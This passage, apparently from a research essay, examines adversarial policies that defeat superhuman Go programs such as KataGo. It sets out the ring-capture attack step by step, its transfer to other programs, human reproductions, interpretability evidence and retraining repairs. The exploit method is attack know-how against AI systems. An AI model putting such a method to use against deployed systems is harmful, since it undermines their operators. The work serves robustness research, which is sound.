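Each player is a point on a plane. They prove that one cycle runs through all the players if the origin lies inside the shape the points enclose, and that there are no cycles if it lies outside. They also prove that any payoff table is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is free of cycles. They call the whole game mainly transitive if the largest disc game in the sum has no cycles, and mainly cyclic if it has cycles.

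The earlier table of KataGo, the adversary, a professional and an amateur shows how this works. Their method first converts win rates to log-odds, which are infinite when a win is certain, so the calculation here uses the payoffs directly. The table is the sum of two disc games, and the larger one accounts for 97% of the sum of squared payoffs. The four players surround the origin in that disc game, so it is cyclic, and by this test the four-player game is mainly cyclic.

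The KataGo cycle doesn't make Go mainly cyclic, because how cyclic a payoff table looks depends on which players it includes. The adversary's win over KataGo is one of six pairings in a four-player table but one of about half a million in a table with 1,000 players. Bertrand and colleagues describe Go, chess and shogi as games that people consider mostly transitive.

Newer work has mainly developed the mathematics. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) use disc games to describe how populations change as successful strategies spread, and find that the populations often cycle instead of settling down. One example is a table of 800 randomly generated players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single trait puts these players in roughly the right order, but there are many upsets. There appear to be no new payoff tables from real board games or video games in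 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for the spinning-top shape is still mostly from 2020 to 2023.

### Does KataGo's defeat contradict the theory?

Wang and colleagues briefly mention this conflict. They read the theory as saying that Go becomes more transitive as players get better, so that "comparisons involving highly capable policies such as KataGo should be mostly transitive". Their adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, is a large exception.

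However, the theory does not fully support the quoted sentence. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, style matters less and skill matters more when both players are strong, but only one player in the KataGo cycle is strong. The theory is much less informative about games between a strong player and a weak one with an unusual method. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce such weak players.

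The KataGo cycle does conflict with the strict version of the theory, in which every cycle must lie inside one layer. Any player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary completes a cycle, because the adversary beats KataGo, so all three must be in the same layer. This puts nearly everyone from novices to professionals in KataGo's layer. If KataGo is near the top of Go, the layers there are not narrow. For real games, however, Czarnecki and colleagues use the looser Nash clusters.

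There are three ways to defend the looser version. The ideas behind them are in print, but nobody seems to have published them as replies to Wang and colleagues, and Czarnecki and colleagues wrote before the attack on KataGo.

#### KataGo may be far from the top

Under the theory, cycles should disappear as players approach perfect play. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo does not play perfectly, so it could be far better than any human and still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where cycles are common.

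The adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo searched more, which loosely fits this idea if more search moves KataGo up the spinning top, where the cycle is weaker. But the adversary also predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches more, which could explain at least part of the decline.

This defence also makes the theory hard to test. Researchers can reach the narrow top of the small board games because a search can run to the end of the game or close to it. Nobody has come near perfect play in 19×19 Go. If KataGo doesn't count as near the top, no existing player does, and the claim that Go narrows there rests on a comparison with much simpler games.

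It also undermines an explanation that Czarnecki and colleagues draw from the theory. They say programs such as AlphaGo could manage with simple forms of self-play because search helps them start at a high level of skill, while AlphaStar needed a complicated population of players. This assumes that each project produced roughly the best player possible. If KataGo is still in the wide part, simple self-play was not enough to get a Go program past the cycles.

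#### The tables contain few exploiters

The players in the eight board-game tables are general search programs with different settings, and none learned to beat one particular opponent. The human tables contain people playing normally, averaged into bands. A narrow top in these tables shows that ordinary strong players form few cycles with each other, and an adversary trained against KataGo doesn't contradict that.

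Unlike the other tables, AlphaStar's includes exploiters. It still has a narrow top, but according to one reviewer the fit was poor, and the training that produced the table also trained later agents to beat earlier ones. An exploiter's trick would stop working once later agents had learned to counter it, but KataGo had no chance to learn to counter the adversary.

This defence works, but it limits the theory to players who trained or practised to be good in general. Within that limit, the theory can be right about Go, but it doesn't rule out a superhuman program losing to a bad player.

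#### A narrow cluster can contain a weak player

A cluster's width is the number of players in it, so even a narrow cluster can contain players of very different strength. In a table of 1,000 ordinary players where KataGo is at the top and each player beats everyone ranked below it, each cluster contains one player. If we add an adversary that beats KataGo and loses to everyone else, the first cluster becomes KataGo, the adversary and the second-best ordinary player, and every other player still has a cluster to itself. A cluster of three would still look narrow on a chart where the middle clusters have dozens of members, but this one includes the worst player in the table.

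Czarnecki and colleagues prove a limit on how different the players in a cluster can be, but only for the random game in their appendix. If every *W* is smaller than α/2 in size, the strengths *S* in any one cluster differ by at most α. This limit is too loose to help with KataGo. In the four-player table, the cyclic part of KataGo's result against the adversary was −1.47, which requires at least one *W* of 1.47 or more and therefore an α above 2.94. The ratings in that table differ by at most 0.53. The limit isn't much use in their own example either. Among 1,000 random players, the largest *W* is typically about 5, so the limit is about 10, but the strengths span only about 6.5.

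This is the most complete defence, because it shows that the KataGo cycle is compatible with narrow clusters even if KataGo is near the top. But it relies on counting players, and Czarnecki and colleagues also say that the cyclic part of the game shrinks relative to the transitive part as skill improves. For KataGo against the adversary, the cyclic part is nearly three times as large as the transitive part. This fits the theory only if the theory again requires both players to be strong.

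#### Stronger players who know the trick

Even that condition may not hold. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the adversary's method and used it, without computer help, to beat superhuman programs consistently. Suppose such an expert is a strong amateur who usually loses to professionals, and that the professionals haven't learned the method. The expert beats KataGo, KataGo beats the professionals, and the professionals beat the expert. All the players in this cycle are far above average, and the expert has no general weakness like the adversary's. The cycle would disappear if the professionals learned the method too, since they could then beat KataGo by exploiting one weakness in its play, despite still being worse at ordinary Go.

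A payoff table designed to test the theory could settle more of this. Researchers could take Go programs of steadily increasing strength, train a separate adversary against each one, and have all of them play each other and a range of human opponents. If cycles disappear among the strongest programs, the adversaries that beat those programs should be good players themselves. If a 17-kyu adversary can beat the programs at every level, the theory is wrong about Go for any opponent that trains against a fixed target.

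Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale in Xiangqi, using the standard AlphaZero method to train an attacker against each of two strong programs. The attackers won only 25.5% of games against a program trained by ordinary self-play, and 8.4% against JiangJun, which had trained against a population of opponents. Neither program lost to its attacker overall, as the theory would suggest. But unlike the attack on KataGo, standard AlphaZero search doesn't predict the victim's own replies, so a better attacker might have found more weaknesses.

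## The exploit against other programs and in human hands

The cyclic-adversary trained only against KataGo, so its games against other teams' programs help show whether the weakness with rings of stones is specific to KataGo. Games in which people copy the attack help show whether it depends on exact arrangements of stones.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, with no further training, against two other Go programs: Leela Zero, which is open-source, and ELF OpenGo, the Facebook program that beat four leading professionals. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, which is roughly where KataGo becomes superhuman. The adversary's search still used KataGo to predict its opponent's replies, so it often predicted moves that these programs didn't make.

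The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). These rates are uncertain because the wins were so few. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and about 1% to 8% for ELF.

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took these results to mean that only one program had the flaw. Tony Wang replied that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,250, which is in the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, so winning that often against them should take at least a top professional. Yet Wang, a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary himself. He added that the adversary won its games against Leela Zero and ELF by capturing rings, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

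The calculation shows that a rating is the wrong way to describe the adversary. An ordinary 17-kyu player would expect to win none of those 274 games, so even 13 wins need an explanation. The simplest explanation is that all three programs misjudge rings.

The adversary could win rarely against Leela Zero and ELF even if they misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does, because a win also requires that the opponent's style lets a ring form and that the adversary predicts the replies well enough to finish the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reports in the same discussion that he tested the misjudgement separately by setting up positions for Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of DeepMind's design. He found that all three networks misjudged the rings as severely as KataGo's did. He thinks differences in style may explain part of the gap in win rates, but that most of it arises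 because the adversary trained only against KataGo. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would win consistently, but nobody appears to have trained one.

Attacks also work less well against versions of KataGo they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the newest network and another against checkpoint 127. Each did better against its own target regardless of the amount of search, even though checkpoint 127 is the weaker player. The poker counter-strategies similarly won less against a close relative of their target than against the target itself. A trained attack evidently contains many details that work only against one opponent, even when several opponents share the underlying weakness.

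### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's game records and then played the attack without a computer's help. On the KGS server he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move, a setting at which top professionals normally can't win.

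In Go, the weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game begins. Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer.

Pelrine's plan, which *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also explains for players, goes like this:

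1. Place a small group in an area that the program controls, with barely enough room to live. The program surrounds it, and the surrounding stones start to form a ring. Dead stones already in the area can also serve as the bait.
2. Surround the ring from outside. The outer stones don't need to be safe themselves, as long as they stop the ring from connecting to the program's other groups.
3. Fill the ring's liberties. An ordinary count may suggest that the attacker will lose this race, but the program tends to play elsewhere, and the attacker can ignore many of its moves.
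4. Throughout the game, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

Wang and colleagues describe four of the games move by move:

| Opponent | Bait or frame of the ring in place | Encirclement complete | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
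| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

At move 95 of the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the board so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move. The mistake is therefore failing to save the ring later, not forming it. Leela Zero could still have escaped at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around its ring. In the nine-stone game, the encirclement had many holes, and the program could easily have lived inside it or captured important stones. The attack doesn't have to be precise, because the programs don't take advantage of even large holes.

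#### Reproductions by other people

Wu and many others in the computer Go community have confirmed that KataGo misjudges rings. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have used the attack to beat KataGo, ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. They don't name the players or give the number of games, so these reports show that the attack can work against those programs but not how often it does.

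Some of the evidence is weaker because it consists of misjudged positions rather than wins. In the forum discussion, Tony Wang mentions a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that shows positions with rings that KataGo, FineArt and another Chinese program, Golaxy, all misjudge. As he points out, a program can misjudge a prepared position even if nobody could reach such a position from an empty board. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones.

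These results make it less likely that the fault came from an accident in KataGo's training, since several teams trained these programs separately. They don't show which shared feature causes it. Most of the programs follow the AlphaZero design and learn by self-play, and a later Go program that uses a different type of network, a transformer, also had the fault.

### What a person needs

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's rank to that of an international master in chess. It warns readers that they probably can't repeat his wins, but describes the method as reliable for someone with good basic skills. Nobody seems to have tested how weak a player can be and still succeed.

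Some skill is necessary, because the program plays as well as ever in the rest of the game. The attacker has to keep the bait useful, stop the ring from breaking out and answer real threats. Wang and colleagues also tried attackers that follow a fixed script, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board or mirroring the opponent's last move. None of them did well against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search. The edge script won 45% of its games against the unpatched version when KataGo played Black without search, but the script failed once KataGo had four visits a move.

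The adversary has very little general skill at Go, but it makes up for this by having trained only against KataGo and by consulting KataGo's network while it searches. Pelrine had neither advantage. He used his general knowledge of Go to judge whether a wall would hold or a threat needed an answer, and this knowledge works against any opponent. That may be why he could beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, while the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against the same program at 40,000. Wang and colleagues don't report how many games he played against Leela Zero, so the win rates can't be compared directly.

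Pelrine's success also helps explain the adversary's bad play, because it shows that a player can use the exploit and still be good at Go. The exploit would work poorly against a person, who would save the ring, but Pelrine can play normally against people. The adversary has no other plan, because it never needed one to win in training.

Another forum reader objected that people deserve less credit than the headlines gave them, since a program had found the strategy using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own training computation. That is a fair point about who discovered the strategy, but it has little bearing on what is wrong with KataGo. Pelrine's opponents didn't repeat the adversary's games, so he couldn't have won by memorising its moves. Wang and colleagues likewise say that the adversary found a strategy a person can learn, not just a special sequence of moves. This favours the competence-gap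 reading.

### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that learned mainly by self-play, beat the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program.

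Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The program's wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, its win rate is 99.0%.

The human wins were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and only three other teams won three in a row. These counts don't quite fit the official ones, since 29 winning teams would then need at least 44 wins. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the teams that won at least once won 24% of their games. A team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts, so the most successful team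 had probably found something that worked reliably.

ONE Esports reports that this team won its ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map at once instead of fighting as a group. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. Early in training, it also tended to fall far behind if the other team avoided fights at the start. Split-pushing may have kept the program from using its main strength, although nobody seems to have tested this.

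Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, told GamesBeat that no one had found the easy exploits that affect hand-written game programs. That is true, but four days of public play is a weak test of exploitability. KataGo was publicly available for years before a training run produced the attack on rings, which Pelrine learned from that run. OpenAI retired its program as a competitor, and nobody appears to have trained an adversary against it.

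There is also no evidence of a cycle like the one in Go. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five were strong, with an average rating of 6,500, and most held the game's highest rank, according to GamesBeat. Split-pushing is also a sound strategy against people. Better play of the same kind could beat OpenAI Five too. Berner and colleagues trained a second program from scratch with the final settings, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. The 42 losses could therefore come from some mixture of a specific weakness and ordinary limits on the program's skill, and the published results don't separate the two.

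### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the superhuman program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. His wins, as described in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) and other news reports, were very different from Pelrine's.

The conditions favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says he had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo searched about 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. Shin's two-stone handicap was worth about 18.5 points, and computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning before the first move.

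- **Game 1:** Shin resigned after 245 moves. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* attributes the loss to a serious error in the lower right corner.
- **Game 2:** Shin won by 4.5 points. He began with a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to complicate the game. Later he cut a large KataGo group in two and won the fight that followed.
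- **Game 3:** Shin won by 11.5 points, playing for territory and avoiding complicated fights. The analysis never put his chances below 95%.

KataGo gained ground in all three games. Shin's lead shrank by about 14 points in the second game and about 7 in the third, so KataGo outplayed him after the handicap even in the games he won. Pelrine, a much weaker player, beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. The versions were different, and KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training in the meantime, but ordinary strength can hardly explain why the weaker player did so much better.

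When KataGo loses a ring, its own evaluation is usually wrong until shortly before the capture. In Shin's third game, by contrast, computer analysis had him ahead from start to finish, and he won because KataGo had started too far behind to catch up. None of the reports describes a captured ring or a trick that Shin could repeat in every game.

Before the match, Shin said that an even game was currently impossible to win. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones. Afterwards he said he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently at that handicap. Three games are too few to show whether he could, since a player with a 30% chance in each would win at least two of them about 22% of the time.

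He did identify one weakness, telling reporters that KataGo is "too perfect" because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This may be because its search evaluates moves against strong replies and so, unlike the adversary's, gives little value to a trap that only a tired human might fall into. A program that predicted human errors might have won more games against Shin, but its risky moves would lose points against an opponent who found the right replies.

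## Why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups

To find out why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups, researchers have examined its win estimates, what it finds when it searches for longer, and the activity inside its network. They can describe the mistake quite precisely, but the best-known explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Win estimates in lost games

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. To measure the error in these estimates over many games, Wang and colleagues used a standard penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program gave to the actual result. If the program estimates a 50% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the result, but if it estimates 99%, the penalty is 0.01 after a win and 4.6 after a loss.

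In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's error in predicting the winner was much higher than in games against itself, even with 4,096 visits a move. The error fell to a normal level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo was probably wrong for longer than that suggests, because these games often continue for dozens of moves after the result is beyond doubt.

In the game where KataGo's estimate swung between 99% and below 1%, the players were fighting a ko, a position in which they could take and retake a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. The rules make a player who has just lost the stone play elsewhere before retaking it, and players usually use that move to make a threat the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer delays the capture of the ring by two moves, which probably caused the swings by repeatedly pushing the capture out of reach of KataGo's search. The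 adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

Even when KataGo saves a ring, it may not have detected the danger. An expert on the team looked at games in which KataGo broke out of the encirclement and found that it might have played most of the saving moves anyway, to finish off a game it was winning easily.

### What KataGo finds with more search

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search on ten fixed positions, so that KataGo couldn't do better just by avoiding rings. The positions came from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits a move. In each one, it was KataGo's last chance to win with perfect play from both sides. The expert chose positions where the good and bad moves were clearly different, since in many others KataGo could postpone the decision with a threat. The researchers then raised the number of visits and recorded which move KataGo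 ranked first:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search clearly helped, although not at every step. In one position KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. A search of 500,000 visits is practical for someone analysing a game, since it would take a few minutes a move by the earlier estimate for a good home computer.

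The adversary in these games was an older version, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against opponents with up to 131,072, and its traps were much harder to see. The researchers took five random games in which it had beaten KataGo at a million visits a move, found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won, and gave KataGo a billion visits there. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of game records on the project's website, the adversary had won these games by between 97.5 and 189.5 points.

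A billion visits is around a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other. The five positions are harder than average because KataGo had already failed in them with a million visits, so they can't show how often a billion visits would correct its mistake. But they show that KataGo can still misjudge a position after a longer search than anyone would use in practice.

### Why search is slow to correct the network

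KataGo would never make a mistake if it could search without limit, however bad its network was. But its search is limited, so the network's errors steer the search away from the capture that would correct them.

The search formula given earlier adds a move's average value to a bonus based on the policy output. Suppose that the network thinks KataGo is winning whatever either side plays. The values are then nearly equal, and the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy probabilities. If the capture comes at the end of a line of *d* moves, and each move in the line has probability *q*, a search of *N* visits reaches the capture about

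$$N q^{d}$$

times. With *q* at 20%, KataGo needs about 16,000 visits to reach the end of a six-move line once, and about 390,000 for an eight-move line. With *q* at 5%, an eight-move line takes about 26 billion. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how two extra moves can defeat a much larger search. They also show why KataGo can read some very long sequences correctly. If the network gives 90% to each move in a forced sequence, about 4% of the visits reach the end of a line of thirty moves.

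Once some visits reach the capture, the bad result lowers the average values along that path, and the search starts to favour the attacker's moves that lead there. This may be why KataGo's estimate often drops sharply within a move or two.

The adversary learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo with little search and 25 wins by the finished version against KataGo with 10 million visits. For each game they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance until the capture, following the quickest route but including any delaying moves KataGo played. The average was 6.36 moves in the games with less search and 8.36 in those with more. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time.

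In six of the games with less search, the gap was only three moves. KataGo found the winning move with 500,000 visits in five of these positions and with 2.5 million in the sixth. In all 25 games at 10 million visits, the gap was at least five moves. As the curriculum gave KataGo more visits, only the deep traps kept winning, so training favoured them. This process did not require the adversary to get better at the rest of the game.

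### Two boards that differ by one stone

To find where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues ran it without search on pairs of nearly identical boards and compared its activity. One board in each pair had a complete ring. In the other, the researchers had broken the ring by changing the colour of a stone or two or by moving one stone to the next point. They chose changes that kept the score within a point and did not affect the best next move or which groups were alive. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

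KataGo's network processes the board in a series of about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. For two boards from a real game that differed by only one stone, the network's activity was similar at layer 25. At layer 26, it differed sharply across the whole board in two or three channels.

The same channels stood out when the researchers showed one ring position to two versions of KataGo, the one they had attacked and a later one trained on positions with rings. The extra training changed the network's activity on the ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

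The researchers also checked a position whose ring was already broken and moved a stone that had no effect on the ring. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't respond to every small change. In another pair of positions, the ring was safe either way, and the channels still differed, but less strongly.

This is good evidence that something in the later part of the network responds to complete rings, but the error probably begins before layer 26. When the researchers compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the two versions that had trained on rings differed little from the rest up to about layer 11. The differences were clear by around layer 16 and larger at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues suggest that the misjudgement arises in these later layers and strongly affects the channels in layer 26.

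The comparison doesn't show whether the channels detect the ring itself or carry a conclusion, such as "this group is safe", that the network reaches earlier by some other route. It also doesn't show that the channels cause the misjudgement. To test that, researchers could replace the channels' activity on a ring position with their activity on the broken-ring position and see whether KataGo's evaluation recovers.

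Researchers have done this kind of causal work on ladders, a Go tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a small part of Leela Zero's network, including one channel near the beginning, that causes its judgement of ladders. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of rings. Most recent work on game-playing networks, including *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), has been about chess.

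### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu gave the best-known explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and the ones next to it. Information from further away passes from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

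Suppose the network uses this process to count a group's liberties. A stone might receive a message from its eastern neighbour with a count of three liberties. If the stone has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Messages also travel from west to east in the same way. If the stones form a line, or a shape with branches but no loops, the messages stop at the ends and every stone can end up with the correct total.

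In a ring, the messages have no end to stop at. Take a ring of 24 stones in which every fourth stone has one liberty, for a total of six. After *t* layers, each stone has received messages from *t* stones in each direction, so its count is about

$$\frac{1+2t}{4}.$$

The stone's count reaches six after about 12 layers, when the messages have covered the whole ring. But the messages keep going round and add the same liberties again, so the count is about 15 after 30 layers. A group with 15 liberties would be in little danger, whereas one with six might be about to lose a race to capture the stones around it.

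The correct rule is to count each empty point next to the group once, which would require the network to remember which points it has already counted. Wu's proposed rule needs no such memory and gives the right answer for nearly every group in KataGo's games. Small loops, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are common in the training games. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. Training therefore does little to replace the simple rule with the correct one.

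Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what was happening, but had no direct evidence for the simple counting rule. He based it on KataGo's behaviour. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the error went away even if the bait was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the bait.

The essay's author doubted that a miscount could fully explain the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring is present, so the ring must cause the error.

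### Problems with the explanation

KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, because ordinary code counts them and includes the counts in the network's input, according to Wang and colleagues. In the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu suggests that networks track something less exact, which is how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. That number can differ from the literal liberty count, so the input doesn't determine it.

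Wu also advises researchers to study eyes rather than liberties. Eyes are the enclosed holes that keep a group alive, and two are enough whatever surrounds it. If a network passes a partial eye around a ring and counts it several times, it will evaluate the ring as impossible to kill. Such an error would explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than a miscount of liberties, since a group with many liberties can still die if its neighbours are stronger. Wu reports that his tests of several programs were consistent with an error about eyes, but this is also an inference from the programs' outputs.

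Another difficulty is that KataGo doesn't pass information only between neighbouring points. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he added a mechanism that gathers information from every point on the board within a single layer. This may not help much with rings, though, because a summary of the whole board doesn't show which stones connect to which.

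The type of network can't be the whole cause either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on rings also beat a program built on a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They rule out convolution as the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that trains against an opponent like itself gains little from exploring unfamiliar positions. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

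Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicate both conclusions. They trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer layers. On 24 of the adversary's games, the mixed network's error in judging rings was less than half as large, and its estimated chance of falling for the attack was 24% instead of 70%. Network design evidently affects how bad the problem is. But neither network had learned by self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly, so the fault can arise without self-play.

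Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. This supports the more general part of Wu's explanation, that a network will learn a simpler rule in place of the correct one if the two almost always give the same result in its training games. The details about messages between neighbours are less certain.

Wu's account has also become more cautious. He told Go Magic that people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and he gave a different example of a rule that fails on rings. Players judge whether a hole in a group is a real eye by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut off some of the surrounding stones and force the owner to fill the hole. In a ring, those stones may still be connected around the ring, so a group with two apparently false eyes can be alive.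 However, this rule makes a safe ring look dead, whereas the attack depends on KataGo evaluating a doomed ring as safe.

At least one other Go program also has trouble with large groups. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether a program based on a language model can tell when a move leaves an opposing group with exactly one liberty, and finds that its accuracy falls as groups get larger. In one test with pairs of similar positions, the program judged both correctly only 14.6% of the time. It is a very different kind of system from KataGo and a much weaker player, so the cause may well be different.

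### Whether KataGo understands groups

People disagree about how much a mistake like this reveals about KataGo's understanding of Go. Tseng and colleagues say that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, takes the defeats as support for his long-standing doubts about whether AlphaGo understood Go deeply or relied on huge amounts of data, and about how it would cope with strange styles of play. Wang and colleagues use the milder phrase "blind spots".

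The one-stone comparisons are the best evidence for the stronger criticism, that KataGo never learned anything like the concept of a group. A player who understood why groups live and die would judge both boards in each comparison the same way, because nothing that matters to the group has changed. But KataGo judges ordinary groups, small loops and surrounded groups correctly, and better than any human, which is hard to reconcile with that criticism. The more modest claim, that it learned a substitute for the human concept, is easier to defend.

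Wu's comments are the best argument for calling the error narrow. One participant in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that liberties are such a clear concept that any good learner should have found it, and that KataGo's failure was strong evidence against the idea that learners converge on natural concepts. Wu answered that there are two simple rules for counting liberties, and that normal games contain hardly any data that distinguishes them. A small difference in how easy the rules are to learn could then determine which one the network adopts.

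The rarity of ring-shaped groups explains why training didn't correct the error, but the error affects more than a single position. Breaking the ring removes the error, while changes that leave the ring intact generally don't. The attack works with different kinds of bait and in different parts of the board, and a person can learn to carry it out. This fits a competence gap better than a shallow flaw. Some evidence still supports a shallow flaw, because the error depends on a connection that a Go player can easily describe but has no reason to care about in these positions.

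Wang and colleagues report that programs like KataGo have also shown other weaknesses, including ladders, very large groups that are about to run out of liberties, and some complicated openings. KataGo's developers dealt with these by adding hand-written inputs or extra training positions. The researchers also built a position that a human can win as Black simply by connecting two groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black when it played this position against itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the plan is hard for KataGo because it must answer correctly every time over a long sequence of moves. Such a position would never occur in a real game, but the result suggests that rings are not the only simple idea that KataGo applies unreliably.

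Wu doesn't fully take either side. He traces the error to a rule that is nearly always right, but he told Go Magic that the underlying problem is still unsolved. He says people can usually grasp how rings work after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of almost every variation. A race between two groups can involve shared and outside liberties, eyes of different sizes, kos, and sometimes a third or fourth group. Wu expects some combination of these to still fool KataGo, however many rings it trains on.

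## Attempts to repair the weakness

Repair is the most direct test of whether the flaw is shallow, because a shallow flaw should disappear with enough training on rings. KataGo's developers began that training in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested that repair and two others by training new adversaries against each repaired program.

### KataGo's own retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that 0.08% of games started from hand-made positions showing the attack on rings. Online players found other kinds of ring that caused trouble, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. David Wu estimates that large rings that could be in danger come up in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so even the first batch would have at least nearly doubled KataGo's experience of them.

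Wang and colleagues found that their original cyclic-adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network, so its true win rate was probably below 7%. They then trained the adversary further against KataGo's network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Judging by the amount of data KataGo had generated since the retraining began, these had 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training of this kind as the May 2023 network. The adversaries always searched 600 visits a move:

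| KataGo's network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift-adversary | 512 | 91% | 6% |
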